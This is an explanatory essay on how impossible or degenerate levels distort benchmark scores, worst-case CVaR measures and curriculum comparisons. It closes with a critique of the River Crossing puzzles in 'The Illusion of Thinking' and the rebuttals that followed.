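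ArgGYM uses both fixed and fresh levels. Its frozen set has 1,440 problems, two for each combination of 12 tasks, 15 configurations and four ways of ranking arguments. Its generator supplies new problems for training, using seeds that appear in none of the test sets. When Deveci and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, they used its results on the frozen set to help choose which kinds of problem to train on, so their main test was a second held-out set of 1,440 problems with the same design. Success rose from 20.4% to 53.3% on this second set and from 20.8% to 52.7% on the frozen one. The similar gains suggest that using the frozen set to guide training did little to inflate its result.

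Another option is to keep a fixed set secret. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that NIST will test models on data their developers can't see. If a benchmark has a fast generator, its designers can instead draw new seeds for each round of testing, run every agent in that round on the same levels to keep the comparisons paired, and publish the seeds afterwards.

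## What faulty levels do to published results

An impossible level adds a zero to every agent's total. If a share $u$ of the held-out levels is impossible, and an agent's mean success on the other levels is $J_s$, its expected score is

$$(1-u)\,J_s.$$

Impossible levels usually lower a mean score only slightly. One impossible level in 1,000, as Albrecht and colleagues found in Avalon, would lower a score of 80% to 79.9%. A share of 1%, just above what Cobbe and colleagues believe any Procgen game has, would lower it to 79.2%. Every agent loses the same proportion, so the ranking and the ratios between scores don't change. The differences between scores shrink to $1-u$ times their original size, where $u$ is the share of impossible levels, and designers need about $1/(1-u)$ times as many levels to detect them. If a fifth of the levels are impossible, they need about 25% more levels.

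The distortion is larger near the top of the scale, where readers tend to compare failure rates. Suppose two agents fail 2% and 1% of the solvable levels. If 2% of all levels are impossible, their reported failure rates are 4.0% and 3.0%, so the better agent appears to fail about a quarter fewer levels than the other, when it actually fails half as many of the solvable ones.

Unlike impossible levels, degenerate levels change the ratio between agents' scores. If every agent passes a share $g$ of the levels without the intended skill, the score becomes $g + (1-u-g)\,J_s$, where $J_s$ is now the success rate on the sound levels. Two agents that complete 20% and 40% of the sound levels would score 18% and 36% if a tenth of the set were impossible, but 28% and 46% if a tenth were degenerate, in which case the second agent would no longer score twice as high as the first.

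The generalisation gap also shrinks by the factor $1-u$, provided that the share of impossible levels is the same in training and testing. If the shares differ, the gap is

$$(1-u_{\text{train}})\,R_{\text{train}} - (1-u_{\text{test}})\,R_{\text{test}},$$

where both values of $R$ refer to solvable levels. Take an agent that completes 95% of its solvable training levels and 90% of new ones, a true gap of 5 points. If 5% of the test levels are impossible and none of the training levels are, the reported gap is 9.5 points. If the impossible levels are all in the training set, it is 0.25 points. The second case can easily arise, because designers who audit a held-out set often leave the training generator as it was.

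Small training sets produce such differences by chance. If 1% of a generator's levels are impossible, a training set of 200 will contain two impossible levels on average, but none or four would not be unusual. An agent that had mastered every solvable level would then show a gap of +1 point with no impossible levels in the training set and −1 point with four.

### Worst-case scores

Some researchers report how an agent does on the levels it finds hardest, because a high average can hide a few situations in which it always fails. A common measure is the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which comes from finance. To calculate it, they sort the levels by the agent's success rate, take the worst fraction $\alpha$, and average the success rates of those levels. With $q(t)$ for the success rate at position $t$ in the sorted list, where $t$ runs from 0 (the worst level) to 1 (the best),

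$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha} q(t)\,dt.$$

At $\alpha = 100\%$ this is the ordinary mean.

Impossible levels always come first in the sorted list. If their share $u$ is at least as large as $\alpha$, the score is zero for every agent. If $u$ is smaller, the worst fraction consists of all the impossible levels and the hardest of the solvable ones, so

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \left(1-\frac{u}{\alpha}\right)\text{CVaR}^{\text{solvable}}_{\alpha'}, \qquad \alpha' = \frac{\alpha-u}{1-u}.$$

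The factor in brackets is the highest score that any agent can reach. With 1% of levels impossible, it takes these values:

| Share of levels counted as worst | Highest possible score |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 0% |
| 2% | 50% |
| 5% | 80% |
| 10% | 90% |
| 25% | 96% |
| 100% | 99% |

Impossible levels that lower an agent's mean score by at most one point therefore make its score on the worst 1% of levels meaningless. Avalon's original set had between one and six impossible levels in 1,000, so the highest possible score on its worst ten levels would have been between 40% and 90%, with the exact limit unknown.

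Rutherford and colleagues designed their test with this in mind. After the agent plays ten episodes on each of their 10,000 random solvable levels, they pick out the worst $\alpha$ of the levels, run the agent on those again, and report the success rate from the second run. They repeat the procedure for agents from several training runs. In JaxNav, their simulation of a wheeled robot that navigates by laser range readings, all the training methods had similar average success over the 10,000 levels. The methods differed clearly only on the worst levels, where any impossible levels would have been.

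The result depends on what the solvability check covers. Rutherford and colleagues call a level solvable if the robot can reach the goal, which leaves out the time limit. For a second test set, with four robots on each map, they checked each robot's path separately. But two robots may each have a clear path and still block each other, for instance if they have to swap ends of a corridor one metre wide. Each robot is half a metre wide, so they can't pass without touching.

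### Luck in the ranking

A worst-case score is still unreliable after the impossible levels are removed, because the levels with the lowest measured success include both the hardest ones and ones on which the agent had bad luck. Gilewicz and colleagues give an example in which all levels are equally hard, so measured success differs only through luck. An agent has a 50% chance of success on each of 2,000 levels and plays four episodes on each. On the quarter of levels with the lowest measured success, its true success rate is 50%, but the measured rate is 19%.

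The number follows from the chances of getting each result in four coin tosses:

| Successes in four episodes | Share of levels |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 6.25% |
| 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 37.5% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 4 | 6.25% |

The worst quarter contains all the levels with no successes, 6.25% of the total, and fills up with 18.75% from the levels with one success, whose measured success rate is 0.25. The average is

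$$\frac{6.25 \times 0 + 18.75 \times 0.25}{25} = 0.1875.$$

The second run in the protocol of Rutherford and colleagues removes this error, because bad luck in the first run doesn't carry over. Gilewicz and colleagues also remove it, using the same two passes that they use to identify solvable levels. They rank the levels on one pass and score them on the other, then repeat this with the passes swapped, and call the result cross-fitted CVaR. In the example, its expected value is 0.5. Each direction scores 500 levels with four episodes apiece, which leaves a sampling error of about 0.01, so an actual experiment might well produce 0.49.

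Separating the runs introduces an error in the opposite direction when levels do differ in difficulty. A short run ranks them badly, some easier levels slip into the worst quarter, and the score comes out too high. Suppose an agent's chance of success is 20% on a quarter of the levels and 60% on the rest. The correct value for the worst quarter is 0.20, but the two methods would give these results on average:

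| Episodes used for the ranking | Ranked and scored on the same run | Ranked on one run, scored on another |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.26 |

With four episodes, the cross-fitted score is further from the truth than the score it replaces. It may still be a reasonable choice, because the size of each score's error depends on how much the levels differ. The two scores are more informative together than either is alone, because the correct value lies between them on average. Scoring on the ranking run gives the lowest measured average of any quarter of the levels, so the result can't be higher than the measured average of the truly worst quarter. Scoring on a new run gives a fair estimate for the levels picked, which can't be harder on average than the truly worst quarter. Running more episodes per level brings the two scores closer together.

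Neither method helps with impossible levels, since an agent fails them in every run. On about half of the full-difficulty levels for the robot Go2, all 70 agents failed. The worst quarter would consist entirely of such levels, so every curriculum would score zero or very near it.

### When a curriculum works mainly as a filter

Impossible levels can also mislead researchers who compare training methods, even if the test set is sound. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* shows how large the effect can be. Its agents move through grid worlds of one to six rooms and must complete a task of one to five steps, such as going to a ball and then to a red square. When the generator drew the world and the task independently, only 2.7% of the problems in the training batches were solvable. The rest included tasks such as opening a red door in a world with no doors.

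The study compares random sampling with two curriculum methods that store problems on which the agent's estimated regret is high and train the agent on them. One of these methods, ACCEL, also creates new problems by making small changes to stored ones. Agents trained with either method learned to solve many of the test problems, while agents trained on randomly sampled problems solved almost none. An obvious conclusion would be that agents need a carefully ordered sequence of problems to learn such tasks.

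The researchers then changed the generator so that tasks mentioned only objects present in the world, which raised the solvable share to 83.4%. Random sampling now matched the curriculum methods, both on the worst problems and on a hand-designed test set, where it reached about 91.6%. The curriculum methods gained only one to three percentage points. Their advantage in the first experiment had come almost entirely from finding the solvable problems. These had grown to nearly 100% of their store during training, while the randomly trained agents spent 97% of their practice on unsolvable problems.

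In the second experiment, random sampling supplied about 31 times as many solvable problems per batch. But the new generator also changed which tasks were common and may have made them easier. A cleaner comparison would keep the original generator and discard its impossible problems before training, so that only the solvable share differed. That would require a solver, and the researchers point out that guaranteeing solvability may mean solving each problem while generating it. Where no solver is available, a method that avoids impossible problems has a real advantage, but a different one from choosing the right order of training problems.

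Rutherford and colleagues report a case where a method worked only with impossible levels removed. Alongside their own curriculum, they tested one that trains on the levels the agent fails most often, and restricted it to solvable levels. It was the only method to match theirs on both the worst levels and a hand-designed test set. Without the restriction it did badly, because the levels an agent fails most often include all the impossible ones. Someone who tested only the unrestricted version might have concluded that training on failures doesn't work.

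Levels that are merely too hard for a beginner can have a similar effect. Gilewicz and colleagues included a control that draws random levels but shrinks them to a tenth of full difficulty. On the robot Go1, agents trained this way completed 61.6% of random levels at a quarter of full difficulty, compared with 34.9% for agents trained on random levels from the full range. The best curriculum reached 64.0%, which was not significantly better than the control. But on kinds of terrain that no agent had trained on, the control reached only 38.6%, while a curriculum that raises the difficulty whenever the robot succeeds reached 45.8%. The easy start therefore explained nearly all of the curricula's advantage on familiar terrain, but not on new terrain.

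A paper that compares a curriculum with random sampling should report what share of the generator's levels are solvable and also test random sampling from only the solvable levels. Otherwise readers can't tell whether the curriculum teaches better or just spends less training time on impossible levels.

### Models scored on puzzles without a solution

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), a study by researchers at Apple, scored language models on a puzzle in which every instance above a certain size was impossible, whereas the earlier cases mixed impossible levels with solvable ones. The study measured how the accuracy of "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, changes as puzzles get larger. It used four puzzles, with 25 attempts per model at each size, and a simulator checked every move. Accuracy fell to zero beyond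 some size in all four. The press widely covered the paper as evidence that such models can't really reason.

In River Crossing, one of the puzzles, $N$ actors and their $N$ agents (called managers here, to avoid confusion with AI agents) have to cross a river in a boat that holds $k$ people and can't travel empty. No actor may be with another actor's manager, on either bank or in the boat, unless the actor's own manager is there too. Shojaee and colleagues used a two-person boat for two or three pairs and a three-person boat for more pairs.

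Whether a solution exists depends on both numbers:

| Boat holds | Solvable for |
| --- | --- |
| 2 people | up to 3 pairs |
| 3 people | up to 5 pairs |
| 4 people or more | any number of pairs |

Six actor-manager pairs can't cross the river in a boat that holds three. After each crossing, either all the managers must be on one bank or every actor must be on the same bank as their own manager. Three actors can cross first, followed by their managers, which puts three complete pairs on each bank. Someone then has to bring the boat back. If all three managers return, they undo the last crossing. The only other legal choice is for one pair to return, which leaves four pairs on the starting bank. From there, either one pair crosses, which restores the previous position, or all four managers have to cross together, which is impossible because the boat holds only three.

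With five pairs, only three managers are left at that point, and they fit in the boat. If the boat holds four, two pairs can cross and one pair can bring it back, repeating this until everyone is across.

The kind of search benchmark designers use for mazes would have caught the problem immediately. Each of the 12 people and the boat is on one of two banks, so there are at most $2^{13}$, or 8,192, states to check. Each size has only one puzzle, so all 25 attempts at six pairs were at the same impossible level. The prompt asked for a list of moves, and the researchers filtered out responses that didn't follow the format, so a model that correctly wrote "this has no solution" could not score.

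### The comment, the rerun and the reply

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment dated 10 June 2025, pointed out the error. A note in the comment credits Lawsen with the idea, the experiments and the discovery of the River Crossing mistake, and Anthropic's language model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen thought the model deserved to be first author, but removed its name because the preprint server doesn't allow that. A later version of the comment corrects a false assumption about how much text the tested models had to produce and a miscounted number of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) per move. It also acknowledges that one of the comment's experiments had too few trials. None of these mistakes affects the point about River Crossing, which anybody can check. But Lawsen also writes that models received zero for correctly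 recognising unsolvable problems, and gives no examples of such responses.

The comment raises a similar objection to Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of $N$ disks between three pegs. Every $N$ has a solution, but the shortest takes $2^N - 1$ moves. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens and 13 need about 82,000, while the models could write at most 64,000. Listing the moves for 13 disks was therefore impossible, like a maze whose exit is too far to reach in time. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed the sizes above 12. They reply that the models began to fail at seven or eight disks, well within the limit, and typically made their first mistake on the eight-disk puzzle after 40 to 50 of its 255 moves.

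In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated both experiments with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time, so that the length of the answer no longer mattered. The model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks, which supports Shojaee and colleagues. For River Crossing, they tested only solvable combinations, ten times each. The model had little trouble with a two-person or four-person boat, even with 100 pairs. It did worst with a three-person boat and four or five pairs, especially five.

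The success with 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds. With a boat for four, the solution repeats the same two crossings (two pairs over, one pair back) until everybody is across. A model that has found this pattern only has to write out the 197 crossings accurately, without further search. The five-pair puzzle with a boat for three has a much shorter solution but leaves far less room for error. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues recognise that difficulty doesn't grow steadily with size, but their explanation wrongly describes puzzles with more than five pairs and a boat for three as having many solutions. By their own condition, these puzzles have none.

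Shojaee and colleagues responded to their critics in a revised version of the paper. They restrict the River Crossing analysis to fewer than six pairs, arguing that larger puzzles need a boat for four and are then "less suitable for evaluating planning capabilities". They don't say that the puzzles they had used were impossible. They maintain that their main finding stands because the models mostly failed from three pairs on, and the three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 moves.

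### What remains of the River Crossing result

Shojaee and colleagues are right on the last point. Their error invalidates every score for six or more pairs, and any conclusion about accuracy or effort at those sizes. A failure on three, four or five pairs is still a failure on a solvable puzzle. The other three puzzles have solutions at every size, so the error doesn't affect them, though answer length in Tower of Hanoi is a separate question.

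| Pairs | Boat | Solution exists | Shojaee and colleagues | Dellibarda Varela and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2–3 | 2 | yes | most models fail at 3 | little difficulty |
| 4–5 | 3 | yes | mostly failures | hardest cases |
| 6 or more | 3 | no | failures, by necessity | not tested |
| 6 or more | 4 | yes | not tested | little difficulty, up to 100 pairs |

Only four puzzle sizes are valid, from two to five pairs, and the boat changes halfway through, so the sizes don't form a single scale of difficulty. The remaining results show that the models of early 2025 failed at a short planning puzzle. This finding is narrower than the claim that accuracy collapses as puzzles grow.

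The rerun doesn't refute this narrower claim. The three-pair puzzle was solvable in the original study too, so removing the impossible cases can't explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro solved it. Shojaee and colleagues had not tested Gemini, and the most likely explanation is that it was better at the task than the models they tested. All of these scores are now of historical interest as measurements of what language models can do.

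Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested later models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine kinds of puzzle, among them River Crossing and Tower of Hanoi. They again report that accuracy is high on small puzzles but falls steeply, often by more than 50%, beyond a size that depends on the puzzle. The general pattern is therefore not limited to the models of early 2025.

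A curve of this kind is convincing only if somebody has checked solvability at every point. With $u(d)$ for the share of impossible puzzles at difficulty $d$, the measured accuracy is

$$(1-u(d))\,J_s(d),$$

and it can collapse because the models get worse or because the puzzles become impossible. In the original River Crossing test, $u$ jumped from 0 to 1 between five and six pairs. A program that checks a model's moves can't tell the two causes apart, since it rejects every answer to an impossible puzzle.

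The risk is greatest when the setting that makes puzzles harder also makes them impossible more often. One of the nine kinds of puzzle is Boolean satisfiability, in which the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. Utsho and colleagues name the number of conditions per variable as a measure of its difficulty. If each condition is random and involves three variables, large puzzles almost always have a solution below about 4.3 conditions per variable and almost never above it. Unless the designers remove the impossible puzzles or accept "no solution" as an answer, accuracy will fall sharply near that ratio even for a perfect model.
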